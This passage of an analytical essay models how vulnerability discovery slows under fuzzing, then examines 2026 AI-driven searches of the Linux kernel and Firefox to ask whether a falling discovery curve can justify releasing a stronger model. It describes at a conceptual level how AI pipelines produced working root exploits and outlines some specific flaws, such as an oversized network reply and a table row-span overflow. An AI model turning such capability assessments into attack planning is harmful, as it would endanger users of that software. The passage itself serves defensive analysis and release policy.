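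A later study, *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023), supports this picture. It fitted a straight line to the bug reports of each of 562 OSS-Fuzz projects, and the line sloped downwards in 94.6% of them. When the study excluded bugs older than the project's use of fuzzing, the line sloped downwards in only 51.9%, about what chance would give.

The two studies disagree about how many bugs are old. Keller and colleagues traced 8,114 bugs to the change that introduced them and found that 47% were there before fuzzing began. They also report a median of 324 days from introduction to repair, compared with Ding and Le Goues's medians of 5 days to detect a bug and 5.3 to fix it. Different methods may explain much of the gap. Ding and Le Goues used the first version in which OSS-Fuzz could reproduce the failure, while Keller and colleagues looked for the change that wrote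 the faulty lines. If a recent change exposed an old flaw, Ding and Le Goues would date it as new, while Keller and colleagues would date it as old. Keller and colleagues could also trace fewer than a fifth of the reports they collected.

Within a single project, fuzzing often finds bugs in bursts separated by long quiet stretches, and Ding and Le Goues explain why a quiet stretch may not mean that few bugs remain. Google's system assigns more machines to fuzz targets that are currently reaching new code, which makes the bursts larger and the quiet stretches quieter. Some bugs also occur so often that the fuzzer can't get past them, and fixing one can expose code that no input had reached before. These made up 11% of the bugs checked for this problem, and developers took a median of 12 days to fix them, compared with 4 days for others. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025)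 found fuzzing fairly robust to another possible cause of fewer reports, which is that a fuzz target no longer suits a program that has changed.

OSS-Fuzz has since grown much larger. Shirai and colleagues (2026) analysed 61,444 bugs and 999,248 builds from 559 repositories, and found a median of about one bug per fifty builds. Whether such a low rate is reassuring depends on what a larger search would find.

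### The price of the next vulnerability

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) investigated how the number of finds depends on the number of machines. They used more than four years of processor time to run AFL and libFuzzer on almost three hundred open-source programs, including 263 from OSS-Fuzz and 25 that each contained at least one known vulnerability. To represent more machines, they divided all the times in the recorded runs by two, by four and so on. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly, so each new find would actually take more computing power than they estimated.

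Finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines, which follows directly from rescaling the times. Finding steadily more bugs in the same time required exponentially more machines, because each doubling added roughly the same number of finds. This pattern explained more than 97% of the variation on the programs with known vulnerabilities.

Some programs behaved differently. Sixty-four machines fuzzing the network analyser Wireshark covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. Coverage of the library libxml2 unexpectedly sped up, and a three-month run showed two phases, each with its own steady gain per doubling. A forecast from the first phase alone would have been too low.

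Böhme and Falk explain the general pattern with a simple model. Let pᵢ be the chance that a single input reveals vulnerability i. After n inputs, the expected number of finds is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

If all the pᵢ are equal, this is almost exactly the exponential curve, and the finds soon run out. But if the pᵢ are spread over many orders of magnitude, with about as many vulnerabilities at one in two million as at one in a million or one in four million, each doubling of n uncovers about one more of these groups. In one of their simulations, 1,000 items are spread evenly over 32 doublings, so each doubling reveals about 31. Brady and colleagues assumed much the same spread of fault rates for large systems.

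The discovery curve can therefore flatten because a project has limited computing power. Suppose a project has fuzzed its code for a year on a fixed set of machines, and each doubling of the total search uncovers 31 more vulnerabilities. The next 31 take another year, the 31 after that take two years, and the following 31 take four. Plotted against time, the curve seems to approach a limit, even if hundreds of vulnerabilities remain. Someone with eight times as many machines could do those seven years of searching in less than one.

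In a hypothetical example from Böhme and Falk, Google stops finding new bugs after a month of fuzzing on 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million machines for the next month and finds five critical bugs, which it fixes. They estimate that an attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on 5 million machines for a month has at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug. Their law implies a much higher chance. If a hundredfold increase in machines finds five critical bugs, a doubling should find 5 × log 2/log 100, or about 0.75. The 15% seems to be log 2/log 100, not multiplied by the five bugs.

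The table applies the law to attackers of different sizes. The calculation adds the attacker's search to Google's and models the finds as a Poisson process.

| Attacker's machines | Expected new critical bugs in a month | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2.5 million | 0.75 | 53% |
| 5 million | 1.2 | 70% |
| 250 million | 5.0 | 99% |

If defenders search with far more computing power than any attacker has, as in the first row, an attacker with the same tool will probably find nothing new. However, the computing power of attackers who search separately adds up, so a hundred of them with 25,000 machines each would together have the same chance of finding something new as the attacker in the second row.

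All these figures assume that everyone uses the same fuzzer. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners for comments, Cornelius Aschermann replied that better feedback or better ways of changing inputs can reduce the effort of finding a bug by orders of magnitude. Böhme and Falk agree that once a fuzzer finds few new bugs, it is better to invest in a smarter fuzzer than in more machines.

### Estimating the chance of something new

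*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares testing to a survey of insects in a rainforest. An ecologist catches insects and sorts them into species, and a tester runs inputs and sorts them by what the program does, such as which path they take through the code and whether they cause a crash. For both, the best clue to what they have missed is how many kinds they have seen only once.

Suppose a tester has run n inputs, each showing one kind of behaviour, and f₁ of those kinds have appeared exactly once. Pick any of the inputs and imagine that it had come last. It would have shown something new only if no other input had shown the same behaviour, and that is true of f₁ of the n inputs. The next input should have nearly the same chance of showing something new, U:

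U ≈ f₁/n.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once in n inputs. If pᵢ is the chance that an input shows behaviour i, the expected value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the last of the n inputs showed something new. For the next input the exponent is n, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

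If a program accepts nine of 20 test inputs, rejects six, times out on two and responds to each of the other three in a unique way, then f₁, the number of behaviors seen exactly once, is 3. The next input has about a 15% chance (3/20) of producing a new behavior. A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen behaviors as roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Here f₂ is 1, so the estimate is about four unseen behaviors in addition to the six observed.

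Böhme tried both formulas while running AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours AFL had run 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths through the code, 447 of which had come up only once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447/63,600,000, or about seven in a million. Any undiscovered crash would also count as a new path, so this is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability of a kind the test can detect.

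The Good–Turing estimate is much steadier than the time since the last find. After 12 hours, AFL had gone almost 18 minutes without finding a new path, although the estimate implied one about every minute and a half. After 24 hours, it had found its last new path 31 seconds earlier, although new paths were by then about 15 minutes apart on average. Anyone who based a release decision on the time since the last find would have thought discovery was speeding up when it was slowing down.

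The estimated total was less reliable. After a day, the Chao1 estimate was that AFL had found 97.9% of the paths it could ever find and had about 107 left. Böhme suggested that this was probably the time to stop. AFL found about 300 more paths in the remaining six days.

One likely reason is that a coverage-guided fuzzer adapts. Both formulas assume that pᵢ stays constant, but when AFL finds an input that reaches new code, it starts producing variations of that input, and everything nearby becomes easier to find. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, the inputs had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. A method from the same family predicted that coverage would be 71.7% five minutes later, but it was 83.3%. Such jumps became rarer later in the run, and Böhme found across six programs that the estimates improved as testing continued.

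Later researchers have tried to improve these estimates. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for a formula suited to each sample, and reduces the mean squared error to between 70% and 88% of Good–Turing's. Estimates of a fuzzer's limit are harder to check, because nobody knows the true limit for a large program. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, object to treating the level at which coverage flattens as the true limit. They propose testing twelve estimators on large artificial programs whose limits are known. They would also check whether the estimates for 32 real programs change when the run is divided into 60-minute blocks instead of 15-minute ones, which should make no difference.

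*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes the Good–Turing estimate as a release criterion for ordinary software. The paper applies it to the errors that users encounter in a trial version, and presents the result as an upper bound on the chance that a user will encounter an error nobody has seen. The bound holds only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate was below the true value 47% of the time.

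The same fraction estimates what the next user will encounter when the data come from trial users, and what the fuzzer's next input will show when they come from a fuzzer. Böhme says that the statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting samples. Similarly, a Good–Turing estimate from defenders' searches predicts the defenders' next result, and it applies to attackers only if they search in the same way.

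The formula also needs a count of repeat finds, which most organisations throw away. Bug trackers merge duplicates, so every bug appears once and the formula gives a 100% chance that the next find is new. To use it, an organisation has to keep searching an unpatched version of the software and count the repeats. If a finder makes 400 finds in that version and 60 vulnerabilities have come up only once, the next find has about a 15% chance of being new.

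### When a second finder arrives

Suppose finder A is at week 60 of the worked example. It has found 190 of the 200 vulnerabilities within its reach, developers have fixed them all, and A now finds 0.5 a week. Then finder B arrives, which can reach 500 vulnerabilities, including all of A's 200. B finds each vulnerability as quickly as A does, at a rate of 0.05 a week. Since 310 of the 500 are still open, B starts at 310 × 0.05, or 15.5, finds a week, 31 times A's current rate.

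More generally, if a finder discovers each vulnerability within its reach at rate b, its starting rate is

b × (its reach − the part of that reach already fixed).

B takes about 69 weeks to bring its rate down to 0.5 a week, longer than A took. The 190 fixes were still worthwhile, because B would have started at 25 a week without them. The increase also depends on what is new about the second finder.

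| Finder | Open vulnerabilities within reach | Finds per week at the start | Finds in the first eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A continues | 10 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Same reach as A, ten times faster | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Reach of 500, as fast as A | 310 | 15.5 | 102 |
| Reach of 500, but ten times slower on the extra 300 | 310 | 2 | 15 |

A faster finder with the same reach produces a short burst of discoveries and then runs out, so a few weeks of early access would deal with most of them. The finder in the last row starts at less than half the faster finder's rate but has 31 times as many vulnerabilities still to find, so a developer who compared only the first week's reports would wrongly conclude that the faster finder was the bigger problem.

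A's data could not have revealed B's reach if A has no chance of finding the other 300 vulnerabilities. Each of them has pᵢ = 0 for A and adds nothing to S(n), however long A searches. Any record of A's finds is as likely in a program with 200 vulnerabilities as in one with 500, so nobody can tell the two programs apart by applying a formula to that record.

If A can find the 300 but takes five hundred times as long over each, it may find some of them, but too rarely for anyone to notice at week 60. The same was true of the 1,000 slow vulnerabilities in the earlier variant of the worked example. Coverage guidance brought both kinds of improvement. It reduced the time needed to find some flaws that blind fuzzers could in principle have found, and it found others that would have taken blind fuzzers so long that they were practically impossible to find.

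Evidence from outside A's record is more useful. Suppose other people report 25 vulnerabilities, drawn at random from the 500. A would have found only about nine or ten of them, and the capture–recapture formula would put the total near 500. This works only if some of the outsiders already search in the way B will. Keller and colleagues found that only 9.2% of OSS-Fuzz bugs were of the same type as a publicly recorded vulnerability in the same project, which hints that fuzzers and other finders look in different places. However, that is a share of the fuzzers' bugs, so it does not show what share of the recorded vulnerabilities the fuzzers would have missed.

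A developer can also test a finder on vulnerabilities that are already known. In Böhme and Falk's experiment, libFuzzer never found the known vulnerabilities in HarfBuzz and Little CMS in runs of up to six hours. It might have found them with more time, but someone who relied on those runs would have missed them.

A developer can also run several kinds of finder and combine the results. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) uses the combined finds of all the fuzzers in a comparison as a substitute for the unknown true total. The substitute is biased, but the bias is the same for every fuzzer, so the ranking remains useful. The combined total is only a minimum for the number of vulnerabilities that exist, and the next new tool may raise it. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* predicts that twelve different fuzzers running for a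 month would find more good bugs than one running for a year. If so, a developer deciding on a release should use part of the search budget to run other kinds of finder, even if the main finder's curve is still falling.

The arrival of AI bug finders looks like another such restart. Lbath and colleagues found that reports of severe bugs that had survived a decade or more in widely used code rose to several times their earlier level in 2026.

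Developers can leave less for a future finder to discover by removing whole classes of vulnerability, even if they don't know what that finder will be able to reach. Gaynor describes an old program in which every database query was open to attack because the code built queries by joining pieces of text. The team moved all the queries to one safe function and banned any other way of running them. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities within a week or two, without anyone finding them one by one. If 200 of the 300 vulnerabilities that only B can find belonged to such a class, removing the class would cut B's starting rate from 15.5 a week to 5.5 and leave A's discovery curve unchanged.

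## The Linux kernel searched by successive AI systems

In 2026, several new AI systems searched the Linux kernel for vulnerabilities within months of one another. The kernel is the core of the operating system on most web servers and every Android phone, and it has more than 40 million lines of code. Google's syzbot had been fuzzing it continuously since 2017 and had already reported thousands of bugs.

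*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a flaw that had survived since 2003 in the code that lets a Linux machine share files over a network. When the server refuses a request to lock a file, it can write a 1,056-byte reply into a 112-byte space, and an attacker can use the overflow to overwrite the kernel's memory. Reaching the faulty code takes two client machines and several steps in the right order. A fuzzer would rarely produce that sequence, but a model can detect from the code that the reply might not fit.

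### Arizona State's three counts

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described a kernel search he had run with undergraduates. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* reports that the team compared its results with the 479 kernel vulnerabilities that the Washington Post had credited to Claude Mythos in June. Using earlier GPT models from OpenAI, the team found about 300. It attributed the gap to the workflow around Mythos, so it built similar workflows around three GPT models and found about 600. It then trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities and reached about 1,000.

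If maintainers had fixed the first 300 and the original set-up had then stopped finding anything, the improved workflow would still have found at least 300 more, even if its 600 included all the earlier ones. The team got this result with models that were already out of date.

WeLiveSecurity does not say how many of the flaws the team confirmed, how many were distinct or how many an attacker could use. It also does not say whether the 479 and the 1,000 count the same kind of thing, so comparing them gives poor evidence that the students beat Mythos. The three Arizona State figures are easier to compare with one another, if the team counted the same way each time.

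The team also found flaws faster than it could report them, because each report required detailed research and a proposed fix. A discovery curve based on its reports would therefore have shown how fast the team could prepare them, and would have risen in a straight line whether 1,000 or 10,000 flaws were waiting.

These results also suggest a different argument for releasing a model. If older models with a good workflow can find roughly as many vulnerabilities as Mythos, withholding Mythos protects people less than it seems to, however many remain. But somebody has to build that workflow, and an attacker without a university team's skills would still gain a lot from a model that does well without it.

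### OpenAI's runs in July and October

OpenAI searched the same kernel with successive models. By June 2026 its security programme had produced 24 exploits for local privilege escalation in Linux, according to The Hacker News. Such an exploit lets somebody who already has limited access to a machine become its administrator (root). Attackers often use one after breaking into a single program.

In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a much larger search by an automated pipeline. Some AI agents look for flaws, and later stages reproduce each flaw, judge whether an attacker could exploit it and write a patch. The tests used virtual machines running a standard version of Linux with its protections switched on.

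Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the counts for the October run. The system examined 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them, and produced 1,169 working exploits and 291 demonstrations of leaked information. After OpenAI grouped the variants, the exploits came to 948 distinct vulnerabilities. That is 41% of the possible flaws examined, so the total depends heavily on what a team counts as a flaw. If Arizona State's 1,000 were unconfirmed candidates and shrank in the same proportion, about 410 would remain.

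OpenAI had done a similar run in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | July, GPT-5.6 Sol | October, GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct root vulnerabilities | 166 | 948 |
| Cost of running the model | $513,690 | about $1.21 million |
| Cost per vulnerability | $3,094 | $1,279 |
| Vulnerabilities per $100,000 | 32 | 78 |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) notes that both models used the same research harness (the software around the model), which rules out a better workflow as the main reason for the increase. However, the budget also more than doubled. If finds had grown in proportion to spending, GPT-5.6 Sol would have found about 390 vulnerabilities for $1.21 million. It would probably have found fewer, because Böhme and Falk observed that each doubling of a fuzzer's effort added only about as many finds as the previous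 doubling. The new model therefore seems to account for at least 550 of the 948, assuming that a dollar buys about as much searching with either model.

Some of that gain may come from better exploitation rather than better discovery, because the 948 include only flaws for which the system wrote a working exploit. Bot Mutiny also reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, an OpenAI test of whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been shown, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Either kind of improvement undermines a release rule. Defenders may find a flaw in July but postpone fixing it because they can't see how anyone could exploit it, as PHP's developers did with one of theirs in 2024. By October a stronger model may be able to exploit it.

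Between the two runs, the kernel's developers had three months to fix vulnerabilities. With fewer left, each one should have cost more to find, but the cost fell by more than half. The AI system doing the search had also changed, so the lower cost does not mean that the fixes achieved nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol might have found far fewer than 166 flaws in the October kernel.

The two runs together found between 948 and 1,114 vulnerabilities, depending on how many appear on both lists. Ignoring any flaws added between the runs, the July run found only 15% to 18% of that total. A developer who had only watched maintainers work through the July list would have been badly misled about what the next model could exploit.

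### Many duplicates and many new finds

OpenAI's results also give a rough measure of how much other finders already knew. By the end of the run and its analysis, which took ten days, 61 of the 948 vulnerabilities had a fix in the kernel, another 43 had a patch in preparation and 299 were under public discussion. Radar Digital adds that these figures partly reflect the independent work of kernel developers. Even if other people had found all 403 without OpenAI's help, that would be only 43% of the total. The other 545 were apparently unknown to the public, although people had been searching the kernel with AI for months.

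Kernel maintainers complain of duplicate reports. *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026) summarises an August talk in which Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, said that very similar reports often arrive almost at the same time. He suspects that when one user finds a bug with a public chatbot, the service passes the result on to others who ask similar questions. A simpler explanation is that people who give the same model the same code tend to get the same answers.

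Duplicates are also why the project treats AI-found bugs as public. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, explains that AI finds the same bugs so quickly that keeping them secret only delays the fix. Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, reports that Linux 7.4 comes with a revised guide to reporting AI-found bugs.

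Heavy duplication is compatible with 545 new vulnerabilities because people using similar public models keep finding the same flaws, and a stronger model then finds hundreds that none of them had reported. Duplicates among users of today's models are good evidence that those models are running out of new flaws to find. They are little help in predicting how many flaws the next model will find, and that is the model a developer would be deciding whether to release.

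### Whether workflow matters less for stronger models

Arizona State doubled its count by changing the workflow. If workflow mattered this much for every model, defenders could never be confident that they had searched as attackers would. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, found that the effect may shrink as models improve. They searched a TypeScript program that passes requests to AI models and whose vulnerabilities were not public at the time. In one experiment, they compared a minimal instruction to look for vulnerabilities with a richer workflow that gave the model detailed guidance and a map of how the program's functions connect. They scored each find by severity, from 2 points for a low-severity flaw to 5 for a critical one, and averaged two runs.

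| Model | Gain from the richer workflow |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, a small open model | 86% |
| GLM-5.1, a mid-range open model | 36% |
| Composer-2.5, a strong low-cost model | 20% |
| GPT-5.5, a frontier model | 2% |

The 2% gain is within the normal variation between runs. If strong models generally gained so little, the case for release would be stronger, because building better tooling around the model would not let attackers get much more out of it than defenders had.

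The result may not carry over to the kernel. Galea Curmi and Wilde analysed about 150 files, and the same automatic scan chose them in every version of the experiment, so the workflow affected only how the model examined them. The kernel has 40 million lines of code, and much of a workflow's value there may lie in deciding where to look. That could explain Arizona State's doubling, or its older models may have been weak enough to need the help. WeLiveSecurity does not name the models, so the two studies may not conflict.

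A model can also get the same score with two workflows but find different flaws. For example, each workflow could find 100 vulnerabilities, with only half of them in common. Even two runs with the same model and workflow differed considerably. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the flaws found in at least one run were found in both.

These overlaps show how much a larger search budget adds. A second run increased the number of flaws found by nearly half for the least consistent model, but by only about 10% for the most consistent. The capture–recapture formula implies that two runs of the most consistent model found about 99% of the flaws that model could find. The formula tends to overestimate this share, but a developer who relied on this model alone would have good reason to think the search was nearly over.

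Other models would have found much more. In their main experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and supporting software, twice each, and confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. The best combination found 60.4% of them, or about 160, and the others found the remaining 105 or so. About 38 of the 265 were each found by only one model. The full set took 48 runs instead of two, so some of the difference comes from the extra searching. Still, the most consistent model would have gained little from more runs, and AI systems that existed at the time could find the flaws that the best combination missed.

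Some cheaper models found about as many vulnerabilities as the frontier models at a tenth of the cost, although the frontier models made fewer false reports. Weaker models are therefore worth including when defenders combine several kinds of finder. The limited overlap between what different models found is worrying for release decisions, because one model's discovery curve would be a poor guide to what another could find even if workflow made no difference.

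### Eighteen busy months

Kroah-Hartman expects the surge in reports to pass. In Samuel's summary, he compared AI models with fuzzers and static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. These tools also found a great many bugs at first, and the kernel's developers coped. He told the audience to expect about eighteen fairly busy months and to install updates faster. He thinks the surge results from the industry's decades of neglecting software quality, and that the new tools are finding bugs nobody had taken the time to look for.

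Lbath and colleagues report that others expect the supply of bugs to run out once AI has searched the existing code, but they themselves treat depletion as an open question. WeLiveSecurity's article also expresses hope that discoveries will peak, but adds that once the old code has been searched, new discoveries would come from improvements to the model.

Some evidence supports Kroah-Hartman's view. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* quotes Phoronix as saying that the newly found vulnerabilities are mostly low priority and often in old or obscure drivers, the parts of the kernel that operate particular devices. This would be expected if the surge came from a backlog of old flaws. Fuzzing is also a precedent, since reports of old bugs fell steeply in the projects that joined OSS-Fuzz.

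Fixing the flaws also looks feasible. Developers fixed nearly 2,000 vulnerabilities with CVE records in Linux 7.2, and a new version appears every nine or ten weeks, so OpenAI's 948 amount to about half of one version's fixes. AI writes some of the fixes. In BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports, according to *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* in Tom's Hardware. Maintainers still have to check submissions. Kroah-Hartman said that even the best models are wrong in a quarter to a third of their reports, and that maintainers ask for a proposed fix with each report to filter out the bad ones. OpenAI's pipeline had a similar failure rate before filtering, since it could not reproduce 25% of its candidates.

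So far, however, the number of finds has risen. In May 2026, *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* quoted Kroah-Hartman as saying, "I don't see any real uptick in our actual bug fixes." He also considered the recent flaws minor, since few systems now have untrusted users. By September, his own slides showed a roughly fourfold rise in recorded vulnerabilities per version. The October run found 948 ways for a limited user to take over a standard Linux system.

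The fuzzing precedent also depends on the tool staying much the same. OpenAI went from 24 exploits in June to 948 vulnerabilities in October, using at least two models. Kroah-Hartman's eighteen months, counted from the August talk, run until February 2028, and several stronger models will probably arrive before then. Each could start a new surge of discoveries in code that earlier models had finished searching.

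Even a full return to the rate before the surge would not satisfy a release rule that requires finds to be rare. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) reports around 500 vulnerabilities per version, or about 50 a week, for most of the period before the surge. Despite constant fuzzing, the count showed no clear decline from Linux 6.9 until the jump at 7.0. Kroah-Hartman predicts that maintainers will be able to manage the work, which is a much weaker claim than that attackers will find nothing.

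A more direct test of depletion would run the same model, with the same workflow and budget, on each new version of the kernel and count only the flaws in code written before 2026. OpenAI could do this with GPT-5.6 Sol, starting from its July result of 166 vulnerabilities for $513,690.

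## Firefox and the argument that vulnerabilities are finite

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, expects defenders to find all the bugs there are. That is more optimistic than the view of the Linux kernel's maintainers, who expect the surge of AI-found bugs to become manageable. If Mozilla is right, an AI developer could wait to release a model until defenders had finished searching the most important software.

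Firefox is a good candidate for such a result. One organisation controls the code, and most users get updates automatically. Mozilla's engineers also started using AI to search for vulnerabilities early in 2026 and switched to stronger models as they got access to them.

### From 22 bugs to 423 fixes in a month

In 2025 Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month, according to a chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. The average was 21.5, with no significant fall during the year. Mozilla and Anthropic then searched the browser with Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a first pass with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150. From all sources, Mozilla fixed 61 security bugs in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. The April figure is slightly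 more than the total for the previous fifteen months.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the 423 bugs. The three figures of 37 are approximate because Mozilla says only that 111 bugs split roughly into thirds.

| Who or what found the bug | Fixes in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
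| Other AI models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Outside reporters | 41 |

AI models in Mozilla's pipeline therefore found about four fifths of the bugs. The other 78 or so were still more than three times a normal month's total, and some of the outside reporters probably used AI too.

Mozilla built a new search system between the two counts, so the jump from 22 to 271 does not measure the difference between the two models. The system runs on many virtual machines at once, with a model searching a single file on each. Mozilla essentially tells the model that this part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and write a test case. The model can run its test cases, so it can discard ideas that don't work. In Mozilla's earlier experiments, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, and they produced too many false alarms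 to be practical. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told an interviewer, in remarks quoted by TechRadar, that the new system produces "almost no false positives".

Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so that an attacker who takes over the process still cannot control the computer. When the model tries to escape the sandbox, Mozilla lets it alter the code inside, as an attacker who had already broken in could. Engineers then remove duplicates, judge how serious each bug is and write a fix. More than 100 people contributed code.

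Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases a high rating on symptoms such as a program using memory it has already released, and it generally doesn't check whether anyone could write a working exploit. That policy is sensible for a team that intends to fix every bug, but it means the 271 bugs are not comparable with OpenAI's 948 kernel vulnerabilities, each of which came with a working exploit.

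Almost none of the 271 bugs appear individually in the CVE catalogue. Mozilla grouped bugs found by its own staff into "rollup" records, and Firefox 150 had three such records, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is higher than 271 because it includes bugs found by fuzzing, manual inspection and other models. Under a release rule based on CVE records, those 316 bugs would have counted as three finds.

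### Holley's case that defenders can finish

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders can now win decisively. The argument runs as follows:

1. A browser has a large but finite number of vulnerabilities. Attackers have had the advantage because defenders could not search everything, and an attacker needs only one way in.
2. Fuzzers cover some code much better than other code. Experts find what fuzzers miss by reasoning about the source code, but there are few such experts. An attacker could therefore spend months of skilled work on a bug that no defender had time to look for.
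3. Mythos Preview can reason about source code too. Mozilla has found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find and the model can't.
4. Nor has Mozilla seen the model find a bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Firefox's design is modular so that people can reason about it, and Holley therefore doubts that future models will discover flaws beyond human understanding.
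5. Since machines can now find cheaply whatever an attacker could find, defenders can find all of it.

Any program has a finite number of vulnerabilities at a given moment, but that fact alone does little to support the argument. Anderson's imaginary product also had a finite number of bugs, yet its defender needed 300 years to be fairly sure of finding a particular one. The argument depends on how many vulnerabilities there are and how long each takes to find.

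The comparison with human experts covers only the kinds of vulnerability a model can find, so it does not show that the model can find every instance, as the conclusion requires. A model could find examples of every known kind and still miss half the instances of each. The best AI system in Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests missed about 40% of the confirmed flaws in a program far smaller than Firefox. Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's old bugs, and that it was mainly scanning areas chosen using staff judgment and automated signals.

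Holley's doubt about new kinds of flaw is based on the flaws found so far. If the 271 flaws were a random sample of those Mythos Preview can find in Firefox, and an elite human could have found all of them, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.1% of the flaws the model can find are beyond an elite human. But the dispute is about flaws that only a later model would find, and a sample of what this model can find doesn't include any of those.

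It is also hard to say what a human could have found. One bug involved an HTML table cell with a row span of zero, which makes the cell extend over all the remaining rows. A very small test page added more than 65,535 rows, which got around the usual limit and overflowed a 16-bit field. Anyone with some programming experience can follow this once it is explained, but fuzzers missed it for years. Other bugs in Mozilla's sample were 15 and 20 years old.

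Holley could be right that every future flaw will be understandable and still be wrong about how many are left, because people may discover new kinds of flaw that nobody has thought to count. For example, Spectre, which researchers published in January 2018, exploits the way processors guess which instructions they will need next, and could let a web page read memory it should not have access to. Humans discovered Spectre and can explain it, but nobody counting browser bugs in 2017 would have allowed for it.

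Holley mentions one exception. If AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

The argument is more convincing when limited to attackers who use the same model as the defenders. Mozilla can run the model for months with a large budget and fix what it finds, so an attacker who later gets the same model should find much less. Mozilla also planned to have models scan each change as programmers submit it, which would reduce the number of vulnerabilities that new code adds. In the earlier example, new code added one vulnerability every two weeks, which kept ten in the product indefinitely. If a scan caught 90% of them before release, the number in the product would settle at one, and finds would drop to one every twenty weeks. The scan would have to catch more than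 97% of new vulnerabilities to meet the rule that requires a 95% chance of four weeks without a find.

Even then, the lack of new findings would partly reflect the model's weaknesses, because a vulnerability that the scan misses is likely to be hard for the same model to find later.

### Sparse or plentiful

In 2014, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. Each fix noticeably reduces the number left only if they are sparse. Dan Geer, a security expert at the investment firm In-Q-Tel, took up the question later that year in the talk *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*. He proposed that the US government buy vulnerabilities at prices nobody else would match and publish them all, which would be worthwhile only if they were sparse. Ten years earlier, Rescorla had failed to find depletion,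 which suggested that they were plentiful.

The two views predict different discovery curves. Suppose a finder can reach N vulnerabilities, all equally easy to find, and developers fix 271 of them. With the same effort, the finder's discovery rate then falls by a fraction 271/N, which is 90% if N is 300, 27% if N is 1,000 and 2.7% if N is 10,000. In a month with about 400 finds, chance alone typically moves the count by about 5%, so only the first two falls would be easy to see. If vulnerabilities are sparse, separate finders should also report many of the same ones.

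Schneier suspected that vulnerabilities were plentiful, but pointed out that some are much easier to find than others, so different people often find the same one. For example, two groups independently discovered Heartbleed within days of each other. In Firefox, how plentiful vulnerabilities seemed also depended on who was looking. The hardened browser appeared to have few serious vulnerabilities in 2025, and Mozilla writes that a single bug of the kind Mythos Preview found would have been a red alert that year. Mythos Preview then found hundreds of vulnerabilities in largely the same code.

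### The counts after April

Mozilla's chart of monthly fixes ends in April. CVE records from the following months can't be used to extend it because Mozilla was still using rollups, which group several bugs in one entry. Mozilla later stopped doing this, and its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), published on 13 October, explains that each internally found memory-safety bug now gets its own entry.

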